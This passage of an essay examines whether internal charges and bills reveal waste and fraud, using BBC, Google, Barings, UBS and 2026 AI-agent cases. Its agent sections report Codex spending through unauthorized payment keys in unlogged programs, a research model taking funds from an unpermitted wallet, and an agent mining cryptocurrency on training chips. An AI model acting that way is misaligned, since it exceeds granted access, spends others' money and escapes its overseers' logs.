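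The BBC could also compare its costs with outside prices. Childs (1997) reports in *The BBC R&D in the 90s* that by the end of 1995 the BBC's costs were similar to those of outside facilities companies, and in many cases lower. Childs was the BBC's head of research and development, so this is an insider's account. The government was also an overseer, because it had to decide whether to renew the BBC's charter. Wegg-Prosser concludes that Producer Choice helped to secure the renewal because it brought new cost measurements and accountability. The charter decision gave the BBC's management a strong motive to report savings, and the early prices were not always reliable evidence of cost. Leapman reported that many units traded at a loss in the first six months to match outside suppliers, so an overseer would have had to check each unit's losses as well as its prices.

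The system also created waste. Former staff quoted by Pebble Mill, a website about the BBC's old Birmingham studios, remember that once the BBC charged for borrowing records, buying them at HMV was much cheaper. Netribution's *BBC Axes Birt's "Producer Choice" Internal Market* reports that researchers rang bookshops to avoid in-house fact-checking charges of more than £150, and that radio producers hired halls in London's West End because the BBC's own radio theatre cost more. These workarounds saved programmes money, but the BBC still had to pay for the library and the theatre.

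*What are we telling the nation*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the BBC's in-house producers paid a 15% surcharge towards its corporate centre, which independent producers did not. Suppose an in-house team could make a programme for £100,000, or £115,000 with the surcharge, and an independent company offered to make it for £108,000. The channel would appear to save £7,000 by going outside, but if the corporate centre cost the same either way, the BBC as a whole would spend £8,000 more. The in-house producers would lose the work, and an overseer who watched only the refusals could easily blame them, even though the lost commission might be a sign of waste in the corporate centre.

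Billing also added costs. One head of department told The Independent that he was having to hire people to deal with the paperwork while the BBC was cutting thousands of jobs. After only seven months, Birt announced that he would merge the 480 units into fewer than 200, partly because producers complained of having to pay separately for even the smallest transactions. According to *BBC libraries drop internal market* (2000), a notice from the broadcasting union BECTU, the libraries were still billing about 400,000 requests a year one by one in 2000, when a new director-general, Greg Dyke, ended most of the charges. If each bill took five minutes of staff time, that was about 33,000 hours a year, or roughly 20 full-time jobs.

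Dyke replaced these bills with one annual payment from each programme department, but kept charges for items bought from outside, for copying sheet music and for help from specialist researchers. This division is sensible. Lending a tape that the BBC already owns costs very little, so charging for it mostly discourages people from using it, whereas a researcher who spends an hour on one programme can't spend it on another. The library could still record who borrowed what, so an overseer lost little information when the individual bills ended.

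In other parts of the BBC, buyers and sellers had too little freedom for their choices to be good evidence. The research department, for example, got most of its budget from headquarters, and a unit at the corporate centre acted as its customer. Childs describes the department struggling to serve several customers with different priorities, and the BBC abandoned the arrangement in 1996. In the same year Birt separated the people who commissioned programmes from those who made them. The commissioners could buy from independent companies, but in-house producers could not sell to other broadcasters, so the producers had little bargaining power. The BBC responded in 1997 by guaranteeing them 60% of programme spending on its two main channels. The law already reserved 25% for independents, so Deakin and colleagues calculate that only 15% was open to both. A commissioner's choice between in-house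 and independent producers was informative only within that 15%.

Deakin and colleagues, who interviewed people across the industry between 1996 and 2004, conclude that the internal market made the BBC more aware of its costs. They also found more bureaucracy, high coordination costs, and a widespread view that the market had discouraged innovation. An overseer would have trouble finding any such effect on innovation in the accounts, because a programme that a producer decided was too risky to propose generates no charges.

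### Google's auction of computing capacity

Google tried an internal market in computing resources, which are much closer to what AI agents use. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes six experimental auctions that the company held over several months. Engineering teams received budget dollars and used them to trade long-term rights to processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters (large groups of machines). The auctions had about 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource. Before the auctions, Google had charged a fixed price.

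A team's bid named one or more bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same mix of processors and memory in any of three clusters, and the most it would pay. Google set a minimum, or reserve, price for each resource by a formula:

reserve price = cost × a weight that rises with utilization

The weight was above one for overused resources and at or below one for underused ones. It rose steeply near full capacity, because Google wanted teams to leave clusters that were 99% full but didn't care whether they moved between two that were mostly empty.

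A computer then ran the auction on the teams' behalf. It started at the reserve prices, added up what every team wanted, and kept raising the price wherever demand exceeded supply until there was no excess demand left. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors to sell at a reserve price of $1. Two teams want 60 each, and one would pay up to $2.20 per processor while the other would pay up to $1.50. At $1 they want 120 in total, so the price rises until it passes $1.50 and the second team drops out. The first team gets its 60 processors for slightly more than $1.50 each, and the other 40 remain unsold because the auction's rules give a team its whole bundle or nothing.

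The price in this example shows roughly what the processors were worth to the losing team, and only that the winner valued them at least as much. To learn about the $2.20, Google would have to look at the winner's bid, as the overseer of two negotiating units would.

The auctions had some of the effects Google wanted. Prices rose for resources that had been oversubscribed, and several groups moved to less crowded clusters. Most bids were for underused clusters, and most offers to sell were for overused ones. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in overall utilization, but they give no figure and had no comparison group, and they call the results preliminary.

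Google already knew which clusters were crowded and which were idle, since it calculated the reserve prices from measured utilization. A utilization chart would have shown the same thing sooner than an auction held every few weeks. The new information was how teams responded to the prices. Some large teams sold their space in expensive clusters and left. Others paid a large premium to keep growing there, although they could have had the same resources for much less elsewhere.

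Stokely and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of moving, because engineers have to reconfigure a program before it can run somewhere else. If a team pays $15 for each of 100 processors when it could have paid $8 in another cluster, it is acting as though moving would cost at least $700. To assign teams to clusters well by command, headquarters would have had to estimate that cost for every team. But the $700 is a reliable estimate only if the team's budget was set well. A team with more budget dollars than it needed might have stayed because nobody wanted to do the work of moving.

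The bids may have become less informative over time. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's bid and the final price fell from 0.92% to 0.25% and then to 0.09%. At first, teams had bid close to the old fixed price. Later they bid close to the market price, which Google displayed on the bidding page and updated as bids came in. It seems more likely that teams copied the displayed price than that the typical team valued its resources at almost exactly that amount. In the example above, a team willing to pay $2.20 could bid $1.51 and still win, and no one could tell from its bid that the processors were worth more to it.

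The market also gave teams a reason to release capacity they did not need, because keeping it meant giving up the money they could get by selling it. A team that gets capacity for free and cannot sell it loses nothing by asking for too much. Teams became good at profiting from price differences between successive auctions, and Stokely and colleagues say that this led Google to design a stronger budgeting process that discouraged hoarding and overestimating. An offer to sell is only a hint to an overseer that a team had more capacity than it needed, because a team moving to a cheaper cluster would make the same offer.

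### AI bills in 2026

An AI agent can run up a large bill before anyone checks it. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, checked a dashboard on his phone at dinner and found that a weekend of coding with an AI agent had cost $1,000. He paid for the agent from a prepaid wallet, which charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. This is a soft budget, since overspending raised the limit automatically. Many of Maxio's staff have limits and must ask for approval to exceed them, but Jenkins does not.

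Jenkins saw the charge within days, and he was the buyer, the user and the overseer. He also knew what the agent had been doing, so he could tell that some of the money had gone on its mistakes and on conversations that had moved in directions he didn't want. An auditor who saw only the $1,000 charge could not have told whether the weekend had been productive.

A token count would have alerted Jenkins just as well, but the price helped him choose between models. A token from a powerful model costs more than one from a small model, and a token total doesn't show when an expensive model was used. Jenkins began sending simple arithmetic to a cheap model and keeping the most expensive ones for strategic planning, a saving that is visible only in money. He also adopted a tool that makes the agent answer in short, blunt sentences. He estimates that this cuts its token use by 70%, a saving that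 a token count is enough to show.

The other case was much faster. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts an incident from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. A financial-services company had an AI agent reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent hit a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls to outside software in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live business transactions. The incident did not involve a break-in, though bills sometimes expose break-ins too.

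That works out at about $3.30 a call and more than $800 a minute. A monthly or even an hourly invoice would have arrived after the money was gone. Churchill, whose company runs its own AI agents, does not say who noticed the loop. He argues that a dashboard could not have prevented the loss, and that the agent needed a spending limit that the system checked before every call. With a limit of $1,000, the agent would have stopped after about 300 calls, in little more than a minute.

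Churchill is right that a report does not stop an agent, but he is too dismissive of alerts. If an alert had gone off at $1,000 and someone had stopped the agent ten minutes later, the company would have lost about $9,000 rather than $50,000. Neither an alert nor an automatic stop requires a price. A cap on calls per minute, which Churchill also recommends, would have halted the loop just as surely. A dollar limit is more useful when an agent can choose between cheap and expensive calls, because the agent might stay under a cap on calls while spending heavily on each one. Neither kind of bill would have included the harm to the disrupted transactions.

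These two bills came from outside suppliers, so the companies didn't need an internal market to receive them, but they did need to know which agent had run up each charge. Separate accounts are more clearly useful in large companies, where one person's weekend spending is hard to notice in the total. Uber's 2026 AI coding budget reportedly ran out in four months, and uncapped staff access reportedly cost Amazon $500 million in one month, according to Lichtenberg. Maxio keeps an internal leaderboard of AI spending, on which Jenkins ranks near the top. A leaderboard can help an overseer decide where to look first, but it may also tempt people to inflate their use for show.

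Going over budget on AI is so common that it is weak evidence of waste. In a survey by the security company WitnessAI, which Lichtenberg cites, 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year, and a third said this happened mostly or always. Many of those budgets were probably guesses about a new technology. Uber's engineers may have spent their budget on poor work, or they may have found the tools more useful than expected. The bill is the same in both cases, so Uber would have to look at the code to tell which happened.

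## Do internal charges reveal theft and fraud?

Thieves have much more reason to hide what they did than engineers who overspend an AI budget, and will often falsify the records that an overseer would check. A bill can then expose the theft only if the thief cannot change the bill or forgets to.

### How occupational fraud comes to light

Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves by deliberately misusing their employer's resources. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months and cost $104,000. The table compares five of the ways these frauds were first detected.

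| First detected by | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months | $138,000 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months | $93,000 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months | $163,000 |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months | $138,000 |

Tips expose far more fraud than accounts do. Reconciliation and automated monitoring together found only about one case in twelve. But these figures are shares of detected frauds, so they don't measure how well each method works. For example, 100 of every 1,000 frauds might leave a mismatch in the accounts. If reconciliation caught 50 of these and tips caught 450 of the others, reconciliation would account for only 10% of detected frauds, even though it caught half of those it could have caught. The 500 undetected frauds would not appear in the figures.

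ACFE's case selection adds to this bias. It asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. The sample therefore has few small or unsolved frauds, and none that strict reconciliation deterred. Still, in the 143 Asia-Pacific cases, 45% of the victims had proactive data monitoring, but automated monitoring was the first to detect only 1% of the frauds, so a lack of monitoring is not enough to explain why monitoring found so few.

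When reconciliation did find a fraud, it typically did so four months sooner than a tip or an audit did. Part of the reason may be that reconciliation is better suited to finding missing cash, and thefts of cash on hand lasted a median of 9 months, compared with 24 for false financial statements. ACFE also associates active detection methods with lower losses, but its median loss for reconciliation is the highest in the table. That median comes from only 77 cases, and the middle half of the losses ranged from $25,000 to $575,000, so the difference could easily be chance.

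Some tips may be reconciliations. A supplier who calls about an unpaid invoice has compared two sets of records, but ACFE would count the call as a tip. Customers supplied 21% of tips and vendors 11%, so perhaps one fraud in seven came to light because someone on the other side of a transaction complained. ACFE doesn't report what they had noticed.

A bill can also be a means of theft. In a billing scheme, for example, an employee might set up a shell company and get the employer to pay its invoices. The invoices and payments match because the thief controls the supplier. Billing schemes made up 21% of cases and lasted a median of 14 months. Fraudsters forced or altered a reconciliation in 7% of cases, while reconciliation detected 5% of frauds. Accomplices can also make separate records agree, which may partly explain why frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared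 with $55,000 for one person. Two units that agree on a false transfer price would have matching books too.

The ACFE survey has no category for charges between units, so it is only indirect evidence about internal markets. Individual cases show more clearly how a bill can help reveal theft or fraud.

### Seventy-five cents at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory

Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California charged people for using its computers, and in August 1986 the accounts were off by 75 cents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*, finding the error became an obsession for Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at the laboratory.

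*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) traces the disagreement between the records to a new account that someone had created on one of the computers without a billing address. The laboratory's accounting program could not balance its books because it had nobody to charge for that account. *Process accounting* (Slick, 2019), a mailing-list post, quotes Stoll's later recollection that the user had used about nine seconds of computing without paying for it. The charge works out at $300 an hour.

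An unbalanced account is weak evidence of a break-in, since clerical mistakes can also unbalance accounts. Stoll and his colleagues deleted the account. A government computer security centre then told them that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines. Stoll's team soon caught a user with a system manager's powers trying to modify the accounting records. They attached printers to the incoming lines to copy everything the intruder typed. Over the next ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers, many of them military, and get into more than 30. The Los Angeles Times reports that the West German authorities arrested three hackers, who had allegedly sold military passwords and codes to the Soviets.

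No one could have found the intruder by looking for unusually high use, because nine seconds would disappear in the ordinary variation of a busy computer. Reconciliation can detect such small amounts because ordinary variation cancels out. If the coding unit has a busy month, its purchases and the computing unit's sales rise together, and the difference between them should still be zero:

unexplained hours = hours in the seller's books − hours in the buyer's books

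If a coding unit uses 1,002 hours and records 1,000, its books will be two hours short of the seller's. An overseer who looked only at the unit's total could not notice the difference. But if the unit recorded all 1,002 hours and attributed the extra two to a genuine job, its books would match the seller's, and the overseer would have to examine the job itself.

Small differences also have many innocent causes. For example, two meters that measure usage accurately can record the same nine seconds in different months if their clocks disagree. At the laboratory, the computers' clocks had drifted by several minutes, which made the accounting files misleading, and the local network's clock was off by several hours.

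Nine seconds of computing with no payer would have seemed just as odd to Stoll as 75 cents with no payer, so the price added no information. Billing helped indirectly, because a laboratory that charges for computing needs to know who will pay for each second and has a reason to check that the charges add up. If computing had been free, the machine might still have logged the nine seconds, but perhaps nobody would have compared them with anything. Money became more important later. Stoll found the police relatively uninterested until the laboratory could put a figure on its losses, and he estimated the intruder's liability for computing, network time and the cost of tracking him at more than $100,000.

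Stoll was also lucky that the intruder had created a new account, because the intruder generally preferred to steal existing, unused ones. Such an account would normally have a billing address already, so its charges would balance, and the owner might not look at the bill. The intruder also switched off accounting and audit trails whenever possible. At the University of Bremen, he gained a system manager's powers, disabled the accounting and used the university's links to connect to computers around the world. If a computer keeps the only record of its own use, anyone who controls it can keep that use off the bill.

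The intruder could not get at the telephone company's records. Stoll's team traced some of his connections to a defence contractor in Virginia whose network let any user dial out. The contractor's telephone bills listed hundreds of short calls all over the United States, because the intruder had been ringing one modem after another and trying common passwords. The team matched the calls with audit trails at other sites, found further dates, times and targets, and learned that the attacks had begun many months before the laboratory noticed anything.

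The contractor could have asked about those calls without Stoll's help, but it tightened access to its modems only after the laboratory alerted it. Only five of the attacked sites contacted the laboratory after detecting an attempted break-in. Stoll says a common response from the government agencies he approached was "That's an interesting problem, but it's not our bailiwick."

Billing each department for its own calls might have helped the contractor, because a manager with a hard budget would have had a reason to dispute hundreds of calls that nobody in the department had made. The calls were easier to overlook in a single company-wide telephone bill. Charging them to a shared modem pool would have been no better unless somebody was responsible for the pool's spending.

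### Cash for Singapore

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 with losses of £830 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*. Nick Leeson, a trader at its Singapore subsidiary, had lost the money in unauthorized trading. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that he traded on exchanges in Singapore and Japan.

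Leeson was trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. A futures trader has to deposit cash, called margin, and the exchange demands more as a position loses value. Leeson could leave a losing trade out of his reports to London, but he still had to ask the rest of Barings for the cash to meet the exchange's demands. The Independent reported that inspectors appointed by Singapore's Ministry of Finance found the group had sent S$1.7 billion (£760 million) to cover his losses. That is about nine-tenths of the £830 million, so the transfers gave London a rough measure of the losses that the trading reports concealed.

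All this time the Singapore office was reporting profits. Profits and requests for cash can go together honestly, since a broker needs money for margin on sound positions and for clients who pay late. But London could have tested that explanation:

unexplained cash = cash sent + reported profit − increase in margin deposits − increase in what clients owe

Suppose the office reports a profit of £10 million in cash and also asks for £100 million. It should be able to account for £110 million. If the exchange confirms that deposits on the reported positions have risen by £40 million, and clients confirm they owe £20 million more, £50 million is missing. London could have asked the exchange and the clients without sending anyone to Singapore.

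The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), the official British inquiry, criticized the auditors for not testing Singapore's requests more thoroughly. The board thought that fuller tests by Coopers & Lybrand, which audited the London operations, would probably have shown that the requests had inadequate support. Coopers had not finished its 1994 audit when the bank collapsed, so nobody can know whether it would have raised the matter with management. Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the British Parliament, contains the government's summary of the report's findings.

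The Singapore inspectors thought Barings should have investigated the requests promptly from June 1994, eight months before the collapse. At the end of January 1995 the losses were roughly £200 million, a quarter of their final size, and the inspectors believed the group could probably have survived if it had acted before February. The unexplained requests were therefore a useful warning, but they became much less useful in the last four weeks.

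Barings in London had details as well as totals. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*, an article in the trade publication Risk, reports that Baring Securities, another company in the group, received daily details of the margin calls on all of Barings' Singapore trades. A senior committee in London met every day to assess risk, but the Singapore authorities alleged that crucial information was not properly distributed or emphasized there. Barings had the counterparty's figures and a daily meeting to discuss them, but did not make anyone explain why a profitable office needed so much cash.

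Comparing records within the Singapore office would have been less useful. The government's statement, as recorded in the Lords Hansard, mentions a lack of segregation of duties there. Segregation of duties means that the people who trade don't also record or settle the trades. Leeson was in charge of all of this work, so two sets of Singapore books could have agreed and both been false. The exchange's margin calls were better evidence because the exchange stood to lose money if it asked for too little.

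Charging the Singapore office interest on the cash would have added little to this evidence, because the amounts alone were alarming. But it might have made the cash harder to ignore. At 6% a year, each £100 million would have cost the office £500,000 a month, reducing the profits by which managers judged it. The people who admired those profits would then have seen the cost of the funding in the same account.

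Letting the buyer refuse would not have helped either, because a trader hiding a loss will pay almost any rate for cash. A refusal by London, which supplied the cash, would have been informative. An outside lender would probably have asked for evidence of the positions before sending hundreds of millions of pounds. A hard limit on funding could have had a similar effect inside the group, because Leeson would have had to justify an exception or miss a margin call.

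### Charges missing from an agent's log

An AI agent can leave a gap in its log without trying to hide anything. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), dev112, a developer on OpenAI's forum, describes dividing a large image and video analysis job among ten subscription sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When one session reached its usage limit in July 2026, dev112 expected it to stop. Instead, it wrote programs that sent work to OpenAI's metered service, which charges by the token, and to Google's. The agent used payment keys, codes that identify the account to charge, from a settings file in its working folder. The instructions had not mentioned metered services.

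Codex's request log showed none of these calls, because the programs made them separately. The developer found them on OpenAI's billing dashboard, which listed 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, at a cost of about $453. The bill for the whole month was $812.47, so spending on the other days of July averaged about $12. A jump to nearly 40 times that amount is easy to notice in such a small account.

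This is the developer's own account, although it quotes billing exports and a session transcript. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company bills such calls separately from a subscription, but did not confirm that an agent was responsible.

The log did not cover programs that the agent started, and the agent did not tamper with it. An agent that wanted to conceal its spending could use the same gap, but it could not remove the charges from OpenAI's records. The bill gave the date, the payment key and the model, but not what the agent had asked the model to do. The developer had not switched on detailed request logging and could not do so retrospectively. The transcript, which happened to survive, connected the charges to one session because it showed the agent writing the programs.

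On Google, the agent used the same key as a live product. The daily charges jumped at the right time, but dev112 could not separate the agent's charges from the product's. A separate key for each agent would have solved this.

A count of requests would again have exposed the problem as well as the price did, because nearly 2,000 unexpected requests are suspicious at any price per token. The charges did give the developer a reason to look, since OpenAI took three automatic payments from a card, totalling $329.25. Neither the charges nor a monthly limit of $600 stopped the agent from spending, and it seems to have treated a paid service as another way to finish the job. Whether this counts as diversion is debatable, because the agent spent the money without authorization but on its assigned task.

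Charging for a resource can give an agent a reason to steal. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. On 26 June, an internal research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading app and needed to pay fees on a test network. When it failed to get free tokens, it paid from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens had little real value, but a coding unit that had exhausted a hard budget could spend another unit's money in the same way.

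A complete payment record may not reveal such a theft. A blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, keeps a record of each payment that the spender can't erase. But the entry looks the same whether or not the spender had permission, so a person or agent who knows what the wallet's owner authorized has to check it. When units of an organization have separate budgets, the unit whose money was spent can do this. If the coding unit spends the testing unit's money, the testing unit has less for its own work and therefore a reason to dispute the charge. This works only if the testing unit cares about its budget and headquarters doesn't quietly replace the money.

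A bill is least useful when an agent steals capacity that somebody has already paid for. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes a research paper about an experimental agent that used chips reserved for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which its task did not require. If the researchers were paying for the chips by the hour, the bill would have been the same whether the chips were training or mining, and so would an internal charge at the same hourly rate. To detect the mining from inside, an overseer would have to compare what the chips were running with the list of training jobs.

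## What happens when headquarters sets the internal price wrong?

Leeson had to lie to London to keep getting cash, but traders at UBS, a large Swiss bank, could fund bad investments cheaply without lying, because the price headquarters charged for cash didn't depend on what they bought. In 2007 and the first half of 2008, UBS wrote down its investments by about $42.8 billion, mostly on securities linked to American mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of the regulator's investigation, treats the internal price as one cause among many.

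### One rate for every unit

A bank's treasury borrows from depositors, other banks and investors, and charges the units that lend or trade a funds transfer price for the money. Part of that price should cover the risk that the bank can't find cash when it needs it. A bank that borrows overnight to buy something it can't sell for five years has to renew the loan more than a thousand times, and it may fail if lenders refuse once. Charging units for this risk is called liquidity transfer pricing.

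Until the summer of 2007, UBS funded all its lines of business on the same terms, including those that traded with the bank's own money. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission notes that these terms were more generous than those competitors gave their own units. The length of the funding also didn't have to match how long a unit might have to hold an asset. A desk buying government bonds it could sell within the hour would have paid the same rate as a desk buying mortgage securities that might take months to sell. UBS chose this "neutral" design to support its investment bank's growth, and thought it safe because it expected its risk controls to catch dangerous positions.

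The investment bank used some of the money to keep its own products. One of its desks made collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool securities backed by loans and divide the pool into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest, called super senior, takes the last. Rating agencies gave the super senior tranches their top grade, AAA. These tranches paid too little interest to sell easily to outsiders, so the desk kept them.

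Many outside investors refused the price. They objected to the low interest rather than the risk, so their refusals were not a warning about mortgages. But an overseer could still have asked why the desk found a profit in something outsiders didn't want. Part of the answer was that the desk borrowed at a rate based on the whole bank's credit rating.

### How a loss becomes a reported profit

Keeping the tranches was a form of carry trade, which means borrowing at a low rate to hold something that pays slightly more. In the best-known version, a trader borrows in a currency with low interest rates, invests in one with higher rates, and keeps the difference unless the exchange rate moves against the trader.

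In an illustrative example, a desk holds $10 billion of super senior tranches that pay 5.2% a year, and the treasury charges it 5.1% for funding. Under Hirshleifer's rule, the treasury would charge 5.3%, which is what it would cost the bank to borrow for as long as the desk may have to hold the tranches.

reported profit = $10 billion × (5.2% − 5.1%) = $10 million a year

profit at full funding cost = $10 billion × (5.2% − 5.3%) = −$10 million a year

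Whether an overseer can find the missing $20 million depends on how the treasury borrows. If it borrows long-term at 5.3%, its own account shows a $20 million loss, which reveals the subsidy. If it borrows overnight at 5.1%, no account shows a loss. The bank earns $10 million a year as long as lenders keep renewing the loans, and nobody records the cost of the risk that they will stop.

Such a thin margin gives the desk a reason to grow. If it holds $50 billion instead of $10 billion, its reported profit rises to $50 million, and so does the loss at full funding cost. An overseer who gives more resources to profitable units would make the problem worse. UBS's pay system had a similar flaw. Guerdon Associates' *Is a reminder needed to incorporate risk management into executive pay?* quotes a report in which the bank admitted that pay did not properly distinguish returns above expectations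 from returns "based on a low cost of funding".

### The write-downs and the debate before them

UBS's super senior holdings had reached $50 billion by the start of the crisis. They were its largest single source of loss, with write-downs of about $21.7 billion. At the illustrative margin of 0.1%, they would earn $50 million a year and take more than 400 years to recover the loss. No plausible funding charge would have covered the loss either. A higher charge could have helped only by discouraging the desk from holding the tranches. Because the margin was so thin, a small increase might have been enough to do that.

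The other $21.09 billion came from Dillon Read Capital Management, UBS's internal hedge fund, and from the unit that managed the group's spare cash. That unit had run carry trades in AAA-rated securities backed by mortgages and other loans.

The cash unit's job was to keep money available for emergencies, but UBS ran it as a profit centre. Very safe assets often earn less than they cost to fund, so a unit that held only those would have reported a loss. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, this was one reason the unit bought higher-paying securities. It held about $30 billion of them in June 2007. The traders expected to be able to sell them within a month at an acceptable price, but couldn't. If the other units had paid for the protection its reserve gave them, the cash unit could have held safer assets without appearing to fail.

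UBS's managers had argued about both the price and the growth it encouraged. In 2005 senior management was discussing limits on the size of the balance sheet. The pricing model came up repeatedly, but it had hardly changed since 2004. In March 2007 a risk committee refused, for the time being, a request for hard limits and told the group treasurer to keep working on a more sensitive price. UBS introduced the new pricing model, the Haircut Funding Model, in the second and third quarters of 2007. The investment bank was still adding super senior tranches in the second quarter, and UBS did not understand how exposed it was until the beginning of August.

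A haircut is a deduction from an asset's value to allow for the difficulty of selling it in a crisis. If an asset has a 40% haircut, for example, a bank might charge the long-term rate on 40% of the money used to buy it and the short-term rate on the rest. If nobody would buy the asset in a crisis, the bank would charge the long-term rate on the full amount.

A hard limit on holdings could have reduced the damage even at the wrong price, since a desk that may hold only $10 billion of tranches can't lose more than $10 billion on them. Setting a limit also doesn't require calculating the right funding rate. But the bank would have had to count the tranches properly. UBS's risk reports left out positions it regarded as hedged (insured against loss), even when the insurance covered only the first 2–4% of losses. A list of what each desk held, before subtracting any insurance, would have been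 more useful to an overseer than the desk's profit.

### How much did the price matter?

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had deliberately harmed the bank or knowingly taken incalculable risks just to earn bigger bonuses. It also found no evidence that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. Managers in other firms do distort internal prices on purpose, but those at UBS seem to have believed the tranches were safe. The investment bank's fixed-income managers were even considering asking for higher risk limits so they could keep more of the tranches.

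There were many other causes. The bank relied too heavily on AAA ratings, its stress tests were too optimistic, and senior managers had no concise overview of its total exposure to subprime mortgages. The hedge fund was also a distraction. According to Euromoney's *Editors letter*, it took the bank's top fixed-income traders just as the investment bank was trying to expand in that business. The commission does not say how much each cause contributed, so nobody can attribute a specific share of the $42.8 billion to the funding rate.

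UBS charged its units less for funding than competitors charged theirs, and it lost far more than most of them, as one would expect if the price mattered. But this is weak evidence, because the banks differed in many other ways. Merrill Lynch and Citigroup also kept super senior tranches, so a bank could make this mistake without UBS's funding terms.

A price that reflected risk might not have helped much if UBS had calculated it from the same ratings. Its risk models treated AAA tranches as almost riskless, so a charge based on those models would also have been low. A charge based on how long the tranches would take to sell would have depended less on the ratings, but the desk was convinced it could sell them at short notice.

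### Mispricing at other banks

Other banks, like UBS, charged too little for liquidity. In 2009 a group of regulators surveyed 38 large banks in nine countries about how they priced it. *Liquidity transfer pricing* (Grant, 2011) reports the results and compares three pricing methods.

Some banks charged nothing for liquidity in at least part of their business, which is the zero-cost method. Their units still paid an interest rate, but it contained nothing extra for tying up the bank's cash. Most banks did charge for liquidity, and a large majority of those used the average-cost method, under which every loan pays the same premium, based on the average cost of the bank's existing funding. Grant recommends matched-maturity charging, under which the premium depends on how long the loan lasts:

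liquidity premium = bank's current borrowing cost for that period − swap rate for that period

The base is the swap rate, a market interest rate that prices the risk that interest rates will change. The premium is what the bank pays on top to have the cash for the whole period. The table uses Grant's illustrative figures for a $1 million loan that the borrower repays all at once.

| Method | One-year loan, before the crisis | Five-year loan, before the crisis | One-year loan, after the crisis | Five-year loan, after the crisis |
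|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero cost | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Average cost | $200 | $200 | $800 | $800 |
| Matched maturity | $100 | $1,000 | $500 | $4,000 |

The average-cost method overcharges short loans and undercharges long ones, so it encourages units to make long loans. The undercharge grows when funding becomes scarce, from $800 to $3,200 on the five-year loan, because the average still includes money the bank borrowed cheaply in the past.

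These errors can also reverse an overseer's ranking of units. Suppose that after the crisis one unit earns $700 on each one-year loan before paying for liquidity, and another earns $2,000 on each five-year loan. Under average-cost charging, the first unit loses $100 a loan and the second makes $1,200. Under matched-maturity charging, the first makes $200 and the second loses $2,000. An overseer who used the average-cost accounts to decide which unit to close would close the profitable one.

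The survey shows that UBS's weakness was common among large banks, the only kind it covers. Most of the banks surveyed had no written policy on pricing liquidity, and oversight of the process was poor or nonexistent at nearly all of them. Many of the staff responsible for oversight were paid according to the performance of the units they oversaw, so a proper charge would have reduced their own pay. Grant gives no percentages and, for confidentiality, no individual answers, and the survey doesn't compare the losses of banks that used different methods.

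Another, more innocent reason for charging too little was that the market price of liquidity was also low. In June 2005 the one-year liquidity premium in the market was about 0.005%, or $50 on a $1 million loan, so a bank that charged nothing was close to the market price. Grant's pre-crisis premium for five years is only 0.1%. A treasury that follows market prices closely will undercharge when those prices are too low, so an outside benchmark could not have fully protected UBS.

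Some of the worst undercharging was for cash that units might need but had not yet used. Suppose a customer may borrow up to $10 million and has drawn $4 million. A meter records only the $4 million, but the bank must be ready to lend the other $6 million. Grant multiplies that $6 million by a 60% chance that the customer will draw it and by a premium of 0.18%, which gives a charge of $6,480. Before the crisis, banks typically assumed they could fund such reserves overnight. At an overnight premium of 0.005%, the charge would be only $180 (Grant prints $1,800, apparently by mistake). The computing unit would face the same problem if it had to keep chips free in case the coding unit needed them, because the idle chips would cost money but would not appear in the coding unit's metered use.

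### What supervisors asked banks to do

In September 2008 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, told banks to include the costs, benefits and risks of liquidity in their internal prices. In 2009 a European directive required banks to have a way of allocating them. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors gave more detailed instructions in its *Guidelines on Liquidity Cost Benefit Allocation* (2010), which it expected banks to follow before 2012.

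The guidelines base prices on the cost of new funding and on how long the bank needs it. A bank that makes a three-year loan should charge the lending unit the three-year funding rate, even if the bank funds the loan by borrowing for three months at a time. Traders should pay according to how long they are likely to hold an asset and how hard it might become to sell. Grant found that nearly all the banks with a funding policy for their traders had assumed that traders would hold assets for no more than 180 days, regardless of how long they actually held them.

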